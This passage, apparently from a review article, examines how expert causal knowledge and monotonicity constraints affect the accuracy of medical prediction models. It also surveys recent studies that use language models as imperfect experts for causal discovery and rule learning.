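The argument may persuade an official, but the classifier might have based its prediction on something else, such as the location. The method also allows an empty reply, which dismisses a difference without naming anything that compensates for it. The program can therefore justify any prediction, including a wrong one. Peters and colleagues call the empty reply unsatisfactory but necessary. An official could treat it as a warning sign, but a wrong prediction may also have a full and plausible justification.

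Peters and colleagues demonstrated the method on records of terrorist attacks, with a classifier that predicted whether an attack was a suicide attack. No experts took part, so a program derived preferences by learning rules from the data and measuring how much each variable influenced the classifier when a rule applied. There were 115,192 possible preferences between sets of variables, and they acknowledged that nobody could realistically inspect all the ones the program generated.

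Deriving the preferences from the classifier's own importance scores ties the justifications more closely to the model, but the preferences then reflect what the classifier relies on, whether or not an expert would agree. Preferences supplied by experts would be independent of the classifier, so they could not show how it reached its prediction.

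## When causal constraints change accuracy, 2020–2026

Constraining a model can make its predictions more or less accurate, whereas editing its explanation does not affect them. In the dementia study of the 1990s, FOCL was about equally accurate with and without constraints. More recent research helps explain this result and tests whether it holds for larger groups of patients, modern learning methods and data from new places.

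### Many models that predict equally well

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict about equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers used to start training, can then determine which model the user gets.

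One example is a simulated epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per day. The data then fit β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 equally well. At the peak, 30% of the population has the disease with the first pair of values and 12% with the second. More data from the early weeks can't show which pair is correct, but a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can choose between them.

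D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eyes from their genes. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so each model used a different variant to represent each group of near-duplicates. The models performed about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their performance varied far more on people outside that population, and a model's performance in the first group was a poor guide to its performance in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

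Researchers often call a group of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines it as all models of a given type whose error on the data is within a chosen margin of the best model's error. If the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and the margin is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model of that type that is wrong in at most 11% of cases. *VAR* (2025), which traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, notes that noisy data lead to large sets. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reports that programs can list the whole set for some simple types of model, such as decision trees and short scoring systems. For neural networks, programs have to search for members of the set.

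Constraining direction is one way to search for a model that agrees with experts. If the Rashomon set contains such a model, choosing it lowers accuracy by no more than the margin that defines the set. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that enforcing such requirements need not reduce accuracy on cases like those in the training data.

Even a large set of accurate models may not contain one that agrees with the experts. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from problems in which the most accurate model has to use a misleading association, and they cite Caruana and colleagues' work as an example of the latter. In the pneumonia records from that work, patients with asthma died less often, but treating them as low-risk would be a mistake when deciding whom to admit.

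A very small loss of accuracy may also not be real. In tests on medical data, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with high scores on one set of held-out cases often did poorly on another. Choosing the highest-scoring model among equally valid ones was therefore arbitrary, so a user might as well choose one that makes sense to doctors.

### How many examples a declared direction saves

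Constraints can also raise accuracy, because they leave fewer wrong rules that might fit the data by chance. A standard argument from learning theory gives a rough estimate of the effect's size.

Suppose a program returns any permitted rule that fits all its training examples. A rule that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is the set of permitted rules and |H| is their number, the chance that any of these bad rules fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εm). This chance is no more than δ if the number of examples is at least

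m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose a program learns a rule that joins conditions on up to nine variables with "and". Each variable has 10 possible thresholds, and the rule can test it once or leave it out. If the program can require either a high or a low value, each variable has 21 options, so there are 21⁹ (about 794 billion) possible rules. If an expert specifies which of the two applies to each variable, each has 11 options, so there are about 2.4 billion possible rules. To be 95% sure that the learned rule is wrong in no more than 10% of cases (δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1), the program needs about 304 examples without the expert's knowledge and 246 with it.

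The expert has ruled out more than 99% of the possible rules, but this reduces the number of examples needed by only 58, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. In Clark and Matwin's terms, the example-equivalence is about +0.24. That reduction could matter in a study of 250 patients, but not in a hospital with 50,000 records.

The most important assumption is that one of the permitted rules is completely correct. If the expert gives the wrong direction for a variable in that rule, there may be no permitted rule that fits the examples, and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also requires that the labels contain no errors and that future cases come from the same population as the training examples, so it does not cover cases seen after a hospital changes its treatment.

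Medical outcomes rarely follow any rule exactly, so the program can instead choose the permitted rule with the fewest errors on the training data. By a similar argument, 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/ε² examples are enough for its error rate to be within ε of the best permitted rule's. That is about 6,218 examples without an expert and 5,054 with one, again 19% fewer. But if the expert has forbidden the best rule, the error rate is only guaranteed to be close to that of a worse rule.

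Both formulas cover the worst case, so they usually give far more examples than real programs need. They are more reliable for showing that correct constraints help when data are scarce and make little difference when data are plentiful.

### Nine constraints on prostate cancer survival

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested this pattern directly in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 patients in American records who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. About 75% of the patients were alive after ten years.

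They first asked five clinicians how an increase in each variable would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. When most of the five agreed on a direction, the researchers discussed the variable further with a clinical colleague. They settled on nine variables that should never raise the predicted chance of survival as they increase:

- age and a score for other illnesses;
- four measures of the cancer's stage;
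- the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use as a sign of prostate cancer;
- two grades for how abnormal the cancer cells look.

Vallon and colleagues trained two boosted-tree models, one with the nine constraints and one without. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Even with 68,345 training patients, the unconstrained model's predictions rose and fell erratically as the tumour's stage, the PSA level or a cell grade increased. This also happened at common values, so sparse data at extreme values was not the only cause. Yet both models had an AUC of 0.77 on the 17,087 test patients.

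To find out when the constraints help, the researchers trained both versions on random samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples at each of 18 sizes. The constrained models were more accurate with 100 and 200 patients, both by AUC and by average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the cases a model ranks highest. With larger samples, the two versions' results overlapped.

The gain disappeared at about the sample size in the calculation above. The general pattern matches the calculation, but the similar sample size is a coincidence, since boosted trees can represent far more complicated relationships than a single rule. The two versions' predictions became more alike as the samples grew, but never the same. Even with plenty of data, models that agreed with the clinicians and models that did not could be equally accurate, as one would expect if the procedure is underspecified.

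In an appendix, Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, so that the predicted chance of survival could not fall with age or more advanced cancer. The resulting models were significantly less accurate than the unconstrained ones at every sample size. Reversed constraints had also reduced accuracy on the dementia data. The correct directions therefore contain information, but with a few hundred patients the program can find most of it from the data alone.

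This test is a poor guide to how much a single mistake would reduce accuracy. When a constraint contradicts the data, the best permitted model usually makes little use of the constrained variable, so reversing nine constraints is rather like deleting the nine variables that doctors consider most informative. If an expert were wrong about only one, the other eight might compensate, and the loss of accuracy could be too small to notice.

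The constrained models are also not readable rules. Vallon and colleagues allowed up to 500 trees, each with as many as ten levels of questions and up to 1,024 leaves. Each patient's prediction adds up results from every tree, so nobody can check the model by reading it. The constraints guarantee the direction of effect for nine variables and leave the other 14 unrestricted.

Researchers can apply the same kind of constraint to models that people can read. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes a points system for intensive care with constraints on four variables, including the Glasgow coma scale. Without the constraints, the system predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a score of 3, the lowest possible, than for patients with a score of 6. The paper calls this a realistic reflection of the training data. The reason may be breathing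 tubes, which Gennatas and colleagues found explained low scores in another set of intensive care records.

### What the clinicians chose

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could tell the two versions apart. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient they saw two bar charts, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five variables that most affected the prediction, according to the SHAP program, and how far each raised or lowered it. The clinicians chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

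Participants chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with guessing. Their average confidence was 2.62 out of 5 when they chose it and 2.65 when they chose the other model. The researchers had picked pairs of models with large differences, which should have made the task easier.

Vallon and colleagues then tested whether clinicians' choice of model depended on how much the two models' SHAP values differed for a patient. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for this difference was 0.29 (p = 0.031), so each extra unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 1.34. They took this as early evidence that clinicians can recognise the better model when the difference is large enough.

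The coefficient does not show that clinicians preferred the constrained model. The average difference was about 5 units. Together with the overall share, the coefficient implies that they chose the constrained model roughly 40% of the time when the difference was 4 units and 54% of the time when it was 6. If they simply could not see small differences, they should have chosen each model about half the time in those cases, but they seem to have leaned towards the unconstrained model. This suggests that chance or some other feature of the charts influenced the result. The regression also did not account for differences between the six clinicians.

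The neurologists in the dementia study had clearly preferred the constrained rules, but they had read whole rule lists, where a condition that treats a wrong answer as a sign of health is easy to spot. In the trial, the constraints control what the model would predict if a patient's cancer were more advanced, which a chart for one patient does not show. The trial's result may therefore reflect the charts more than what doctors think of constraints. Its models were also trained on only 400 patients.

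### Constraints that contradict the data

The prostate data mostly matched the clinicians' knowledge, but some of the data in a study of bladder cancer did not. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used records of 435 patients from a British trial to predict whether the cancer would return, which it did in 153. It returned in 45% of patients with the least advanced stage, 28% of those with the next stage, and 19% of those whose stage was carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat tumour. This is probably because doctors treat advanced cancers more intensively, as they did for pneumonia patients with asthma, though Abbas and colleagues could not separate the effect of treatment from that of severity.

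They trained boosted trees with and without constraints on seven variables, taking the direction of each constraint from European guidelines. To check the unconstrained model, they made one variable slightly worse for each patient and kept everything else the same. The predicted risk fell in 90% of cases when they added carcinoma in situ and in 74% when they raised the stage. They checked each patient's prediction, whereas Vallon and colleagues had looked at averages, in which opposite errors can cancel out.

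The unconstrained model also got the effect of the number of tumours wrong in 20% of cases, even though patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the data, as doctors would expect. This looks like an error that underspecification allows. The errors about stage reflect a real association, so one might expect forbidding them to reduce accuracy.

The constraints did not significantly change accuracy. AUC was 0.723 with them and 0.718 without. The constrained model made almost no use of stage or carcinoma in situ, which ranked 17th and 18th in importance out of 18 variables, and relied on other variables instead. As with the method of Altendorf and colleagues in the invented hospital, the constraints removed the wrong effect without replacing it with the right one. A doctor therefore can't use the model to estimate how much a more advanced stage would raise the risk under the same treatment.

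Unconstrained variables can also reintroduce a forbidden association into the model. Abbas and colleagues therefore removed variables that restated the stage or carcinoma in situ, but some remaining variables may still be correlated with either. With 435 patients, the study could also have missed a small loss of accuracy. By one standard method, a model with 18 variables would need 1,454 patients.

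The constrained model did much better than the risk tables that European doctors use, which had an AUC of 0.628. The unconstrained model beat the tables by almost as much, so this improvement is not evidence for the constraints.

### Agreement with a clinical protocol

Hospitals often have written protocols, and a new model that is more accurate overall may still make mistakes that a protocol would have avoided. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this with relative accuracy, which is the share of cases the protocol classifies correctly that the model also classifies correctly.

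The study used records of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years, and a protocol with two rules. The first predicts that a woman with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126 will develop diabetes. The second predicts that a woman with a BMI of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100 will not. The protocol makes no prediction for anyone else, such as a woman with a BMI of 28.

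The researchers trained one neural network on the data alone. They trained another with the penalty for an error multiplied by 1 + α whenever the protocol had the right answer. With α = 1.5, these errors counted two and a half times as much as others. Because the extra weight applies only where the protocol is right, the network does not learn to copy the protocol's mistakes.

| | Data alone | With the protocol |
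|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share correct) | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.903 | 0.965 |
| Share of diabetes cases found | 0.599 | 0.689 |
| Share of diabetes predictions that were correct | 0.684 | 0.657 |

The difference in overall accuracy is not significant, but the other three differences are. The rise in relative accuracy partly follows from the training, which gave extra weight to the cases this measure counts, although Sirocchi and colleagues measured it on cases outside the training data. Both networks agreed with the protocol on every healthy woman it classified correctly, so the whole improvement came from women who developed diabetes. The second network also predicted diabetes more often overall. Giving extra weight to all the diabetes cases might have had a similar effect without the protocol, but the researchers did not test this.

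They also extracted rules from both networks and compared them with the protocol's rules for each woman. The second network's rules were more similar to the protocol's, even for women whom the protocol and both networks had classified correctly. The protocol therefore affected both the network's answers and the variables and thresholds in its extracted rules.

Sirocchi and colleagues tried values of α, the weight given to the protocol, up to 4. Above 2, the network was less accurate overall than the one trained on data alone, even though its relative accuracy kept rising. A hospital that chose α only by agreement with its protocol would therefore set it too high.

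### Tests under changed conditions

Causal knowledge should be most valuable when conditions change. Smoking causes lung cancer in every country, but the link between lung cancer and yellow teeth would weaken if smokers started whitening their teeth. A model that uses only causes should therefore lose less accuracy in new places than one that uses every available association.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, such as predicting income, diabetes or death in hospital. They trained models on some parts of each data set and tested them on others that differed in some respect, such as race in the diabetes data. They used published research and a doctor's advice to pick variables that almost certainly cause the outcome, and a larger group that arguably do.

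Models that used all the variables had the highest accuracy on every task, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new parts of the data. Using only causes did not generally reduce the drop in accuracy between familiar and new parts. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved accuracy on new parts in all five tasks that had such variables.

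Models limited to the strict lists of causes did not beat models using all the variables, partly because the strict lists were short. For death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt accepted only 5 of 7,491 variables, and on seven of the 16 tasks the models with the strict lists did little more than predict the most common outcome. But models with the longer lists did not beat those using all the variables either.

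Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the data sets did not change in the way the theory requires. They illustrated this with simulated data in which

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a cause of the outcome y, r stands for several non-causal variables, and s is the strength of their relation to y. In the training data, s is 1. Suppose x and r are independent, the training set is large, and B is the variance of b·r. The average squared error in new data, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is then (1 − s)²B for a model that uses everything and s²B for one that uses only x.

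| s in the new data | All variables | Cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | B |
| ½ | B/4 | B/4 |
| 0 (the relation disappears) | B | 0 |
| −1 (the relation reverses) | 4B | B |

The model that uses only the cause is better once the non-causal relation has lost more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues ran the simulation with s at 1 and −1 and got the expected results. Salaudeen et al. (2024) had similarly concluded in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a data set is a good test of causal methods only if such relations reverse or become weak enough in the new data.

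In three of Nastl and Hardt's data sets, Machlanski and colleagues found that many non-causal variables kept the same relation to the outcome, while some of the supposed causes changed the most. They suggested that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some variables or that there were unrecorded confounders. Either explanation would defend the theory, but the theory would still be hard to apply. If careful researchers with access to the medical literature can't identify the stable variables, a hospital that restricts its model to an expert's list of causes may lose accuracy without making the model more stable.

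Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, also blame hidden confounders. For example, wealth might affect both diet and disease but be missing from the records. Housing type indicates wealth, so it would help a model adjust when used in a poorer region, even though it doesn't cause the disease. In their results, boosted trees tested under changed conditions were 69.9% accurate with only clear causes, 76.7% with arguable causes added, and 77.0% with all variables.

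An expert's causal graph can help choose variables that include more than an outcome's causes. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes work by Lemmon and colleagues that uses the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If the graph is right, no other variables can improve the predictions of a model that already has these. For dementia, the blanket would include memory test results, which are effects of the disease, and education, which also influences those results.

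Nastl and Hardt studied limits on which variables a model may use. A constraint on direction keeps all the variables, so it avoids most of the loss of accuracy they found. There is little evidence on whether it helps in new places. Abbas and colleagues repeatedly left out some of the trial's 51 hospitals and tested the model on them, and AUC was 0.721 both with and without the constraints. But if doctors at all these hospitals give more treatment to patients with advanced cancer, the misleading association also holds at the left-out hospitals. Expert-augmented machine learning improved results on recoded and later records, though it removed disputed rules instead of constraining directions.

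A model can also satisfy a constraint in new conditions but predict poorly in them. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, trained several kinds of monotonic model on simulated records of financial risk, then tested them on values beyond the range of the training data. Some of the boosted trees gave all such cases the same score. A constant score doesn't violate a monotonic constraint, so these models still satisfied it, but they could no longer rank the riskiest cases. A model whose score always rises with risk could still rank them.

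Researchers have reported better results when they simulate the change in the data. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that uses approximate causal structure as a soft preference when it creates new variables. Under simulated changes, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based methods, but the researchers had designed the changes to leave the causal mechanisms intact. On real census data from other states and a later year, the program kept 91% to 95% of its original performance.

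Nastl and Hardt named predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task on which causal methods may do better. For example, on the invented hospital's old records, the rule that asthma lowers risk has an AUC of 0.53, and the doctor's reversed rule has 0.47. If the hospital then sends asthma patients home and 25 in 100 of them die, the first rule's AUC falls to 0.44 and the doctor's rises to 0.56. A constraint that only stops the model from treating asthma as protective gives an AUC of 0.50 before and after the change.

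## Language models in place of the human expert, 2023–2026

Collecting causal knowledge from people takes time. Someone drawing a causal graph for the 37 variables of the Alarm network would have to consider 666 pairs. Li and Russo note in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) that experts also have to pick out the relevant variables and list the relations they rule out.

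Researchers have therefore begun to ask language models these questions. Language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. They have learned much of what textbooks and websites state about causes, and they can answer a question about every pair of variables. Asking about every pair still costs money, and *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) describes a cheaper approach in which the model checks only the causal links that the data already suggest.

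### Allowing for wrong answers

*Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (Long, Piché and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for using experts who are sometimes wrong. The method starts with all the graphs that fit the data equally well and asks the expert about each arrow whose direction the data don't determine. It assumes that every answer has the same probability ε of being wrong, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each graph is. It then fixes one direction at a time, and stops before the risk of having excluded the true graph exceeds a limit η set by the user.

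Suppose the data leave three possible graphs, A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C. An expert with an error rate of 10% answers that A causes B and that B causes C. The weights of the three graphs are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the first graph has a probability of 0.81/0.91, or 89%. The arrow from B to C appears in both the first and third graphs, so its probability is 99%. If the user accepts a 10% risk, the program sets the direction of that arrow and leaves the direction between A and B open.

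This worked as intended with simulated experts. When Long and colleagues used two versions of GPT-3.5 as the expert, the learned graphs moved closer to the true ones. But the newer version was often overconfident, so the program accepted wrong arrows even when the user allowed very little risk. The assumption that errors are independent may also be a poor fit for a language model, since one misconception can affect its answers about many pairs. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) points out that asking the model to rate its confidence or check its answers still depends on an expert that makes mistakes, so neither is a full solution.

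### From variable names to arrows

Li and Russo's pipeline combines a language model with assumption-based argumentation, a form of logic in which a program collects statements that may conflict and looks for a set that can stand together. It works as follows:

1. Give the language model the names of all the variables, and descriptions if available, but none of the data. Ask it for two lists, one of required arrows and one of forbidden arrows.
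2. Repeat the same request five times and keep only the arrows that appear every time.
3. Test the data for pairs of variables that are independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of other variables. Remove the link between any such pair.
4. Discard a required arrow if the data have removed its link. Add the other required arrows and the forbidden ones as facts.
5. Look for a graph without cycles that agrees with these facts and all the test results. If there is none, drop the least certain test result and try again.

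The last step can correct statistical mistakes even without a language model. In one of Li and Russo's examples, education and race both influence occupation. In tests on simulated data, education and race appeared independent, both overall and among people with the same occupation. The second result was wrong, because two causes of the same thing normally become associated once that thing is held fixed. The two results could not both fit the other tests, so the program dropped the wrong one and recovered the true graph.

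The data can rule out a required arrow only by removing its link. Otherwise, the arrow becomes a hard constraint, and the program will discard correct test results to keep it. Li and Russo found that when the language model's arrows were poor and the test results were good, adding the model's arrows lowered the F1 score for the learned graph's arrows by an average of 0.122.

### Testing on graphs that nobody has published

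The standard test graphs in this field have been on the internet for years, so a language model may simply recall them. To guard against this, Li and Russo generated 54 random graphs with 5, 10 or 15 variables. They then searched CauseNet, a large collection of cause-and-effect statements taken from web pages, for concepts linked in the same pattern, and named the variables after them. Each statement may have been in the model's training data, but the whole graph is unlikely to have been.

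They simulated 5,000 cases from each graph and repeated this 50 times. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the average F1.

| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests alone | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.621 |
| Tests, with the model's arrows imposed directly | 0.795 | 0.627 | 0.667 |
| Argumentation without the model | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.632 |
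| Argumentation with the model's arrows | 0.812 | 0.653 | 0.654 |
| Language model alone | 0.628 | 0.439 | 0.356 |

Four other programs that learn graphs from data, including a version of NOTEARS, scored lower than the full pipeline at every size. The model's arrows clearly helped on the smallest graphs, but on larger ones they helped less than changing the tests' significance level from the 1% used for these scores to 5%. At the 5% level, the tests alone scored 0.691 with 10 variables and 0.684 with 15, higher than the full pipeline at either level. Imposing the model's arrows directly raised these scores to 0.734 and 0.721, so the arrows were still useful, but the argumentation was not.

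The test was also generous to the language model. Another model had written the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph, with instructions not to reveal any links. Even so, only 51% of the required arrows were correct on average, compared with 57% when the model saw only the names. The forbidden arrows were correct 88% of the time, but most possible arrows are absent from these graphs, so forbidding arrows at random would be right about 82% of the time. (The model's averages include some graphs for which it proposed no arrows of that kind, which lowers them.)

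Li and Russo also used six published networks. On four of these, with five to eight variables each, a method using only the language model found every true arrow but added many false ones. In the new graphs, it found only 56% of the true arrows with five variables and 44% with ten. Memorisation would explain the difference, though some of the published networks also describe very familiar relations, such as that between smoking and lung cancer.

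### Trees and rules from a language model

Other researchers have asked language models for the classification rules themselves. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024) gave four models the names of the variables and the outcome to predict, but no data, and asked for a decision tree with at most two levels of questions. They compared these trees with trees learned from two thirds of the cases in 15 data sets. The public data sets had at most 500 cases each.

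On average, the language models' trees were significantly less accurate than the learned trees. Their median F1 was 0.15 to 0.22 lower, depending on the model. They were more accurate on four of the data sets, including two private medical data sets that the models could not have seen. For recovery from a knee ligament injury, GPT-4o's tree scored 0.66 and the learned tree 0.49, but two of the other models scored only 0.44. At least one model showed signs of knowing or having partly memorised 10 of the 13 public data sets. This apparently did little to improve accuracy, because the trees did no worse on the other three.

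A language model can also work with the data. In Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues' *Talking Trees* (2025), GPT-5 builds a tree in small steps, running code to examine the data, try out questions and prune branches. On 16 of 17 public data sets with at most 2,500 cases, its trees were more accurate than those that CART, a standard tree program, built with tuned settings.

Causal knowledge explains only part of this lead. On three of the data sets, Yakushev and colleagues withheld the descriptions and variable names. Accuracy hardly changed on two, but on the third, about airfoils, the average error rose from 2.96 to 3.51. Deliberately wrong descriptions could make the trees less accurate. Memorisation does not seem to explain the lead. When they kept the true description but scrambled the training data, the tree for one data set had an AUC of 0.515, close to guessing.

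In one experiment, Yakushev and colleagues isolated GPT-5's own knowledge by removing glucose levels from a diabetes data set and telling the model only that this variable would be available later. GPT-5 had to decide how the tree should use it. The resulting tree was about as accurate as one built with the glucose data, and better than trees without glucose. Glucose is among the easiest variables for such a test, because doctors use high glucose to diagnose diabetes.

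The researchers also gave GPT-5 directions of influence to respect. Almost all of its predictions followed them, while unconstrained CART trees followed them in about half to nine tenths of predictions, depending on the data set. But a single tree from LightGBM, a program with built-in monotonicity constraints, was slightly more accurate on the three classification tasks and is guaranteed to follow the directions. A user who already knows the directions therefore has little reason to enforce them through a language model.

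### Rules checked by a simulator

ruleXplain, which Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan (2026) introduced in *Causality by Abstraction*, uses a simulator to test causal rules about time series. In its main example, the output is the number of infections over 100 days of an epidemic, and the inputs are the testing rates for people with and without symptoms. The program first searches for 20 different sets of testing rates that lead to nearly the same infections, and picks a few typical ones. GPT-4.1 then writes rules such as

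□[0,14] (Low(Xₛ) ∧ SlowRise(Xₐ)) → ◇[15,29] InitialGrowth(Y).

This means that if testing of people with symptoms stays low and testing of people without symptoms rises slowly from day 0 to day 14, infections will begin to grow between days 15 and 29. GPT-4.1 then writes new testing rates that obey all the rules, and the simulator calculates the resulting infections. If these differ too much from the target, GPT-4.1 revises the rules and tries again.

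Biswas and colleagues tested the method on the epidemic and on a supermarket's electricity use. GPT-4.1's inputs gave results closer to the target when it had the rules than when it didn't. The epidemic rules also worked reasonably well for two new infection curves, and deliberately wrong rules worked much worse.

A simulator can supply evidence that hospital records lack, because researchers can change an input and see what happens. But ruleXplain checks all its rules together, so a good match does not show that each one is correct. The timing of the peaks and declines matched the target even without any rules. This is probably because, as Biswas and colleagues suggest, the timing depends mainly on the infection rate, which they held constant. They also added some constraints by hand and did not compare ruleXplain with other rule learners.

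Biswas and colleagues hid the meaning of the variables from GPT-4.1 and told it not to use domain terms, so it had to derive the rules from the numbers rather than act as an expert on epidemics. This reduces the risk that the model repeats something it has read, but also keeps it from using the knowledge that made language models attractive as experts.

### Wording, textbooks and local practice

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models should play no part in deciding which causal arrows a graph contains. In its experiments, results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and researchers could inflate scores by including correct answers in it. The paper would still allow a language model to speed up the search for a graph, as long as the model does not decide the result.

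Long and colleagues used this sensitivity to wording. GPT-3.5 always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so they varied the verb for "causes" to get different answers. Li and Russo's rule that all five answers must agree removes arrows that appear by chance. It does not protect against a misleading prompt, because all five requests use the same wording. Another response is to ask only for the order of the variables, which Vashishtha and colleagues consider more stable than separate arrows. If smoking causes cancer through tar, a model may or may not draw an arrow straight from smoking to cancer, but smoking comes first either way.

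A harder problem is that language models draw on what people generally write about causes, which may not match how a particular hospital treats patients or keeps records. General knowledge is what a hospital needs when deciding whether to admit pneumonia patients, and a language model could probably state that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But it would lack information about quirks in local records, such as the misleading coma scores of patients with breathing tubes. Li and Russo could not measure this problem in their tests, because they simulated their new data from the same web statements they used to judge the arrows.

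The usual reply is that the language model's rules can be overridden if they don't fit the data. In Koebler, Thon and Buettner's *MoRE-LLM* (2025), GPT-4 corrects or removes rules that contradict domain knowledge. A second program, trained on the data, then decides for each case whether to use a rule or a neural network. It uses the rules as often as possible while keeping the training error within 10% of the original network's. This limits the harm if GPT-4 is wrong. But if GPT-4 corrected the asthma rule, the corrected rule would predict badly on the old records, so the second program would probably use the neural network for asthma patients, and that network had learned that they were at low risk.

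Human experts have had little part in this research. Li and Russo left expert input for later work, and Knauer, Yakushev and their colleagues judged the trees mainly by their predictions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate whether their rules were medically valid. They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training portion of a 303-patient data set and asked each for a rule list. On the remaining fifth, about 61 patients, Claude's rules were right 80.3% of the time and GPT-4o's 70.5%. An ordinary decision tree was right 86.9% of the time, a difference of only four patients from Claude's rules.

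Alaswad and colleagues describe the rules as in line with medical intuition, but several contradict it. One of GPT-4o's rules predicts no heart disease for patients with a certain type of chest pain if exercise brings on angina. Another predicts no disease when an exercise test shows a large ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical signal that usually suggests poor blood supply. The labels in the data were probably reversed, since such rules would otherwise be unlikely to score so well. The prompt also told both models not to use outside medical knowledge. A cardiologist asked to rate these rules would have had good reason to question the data.
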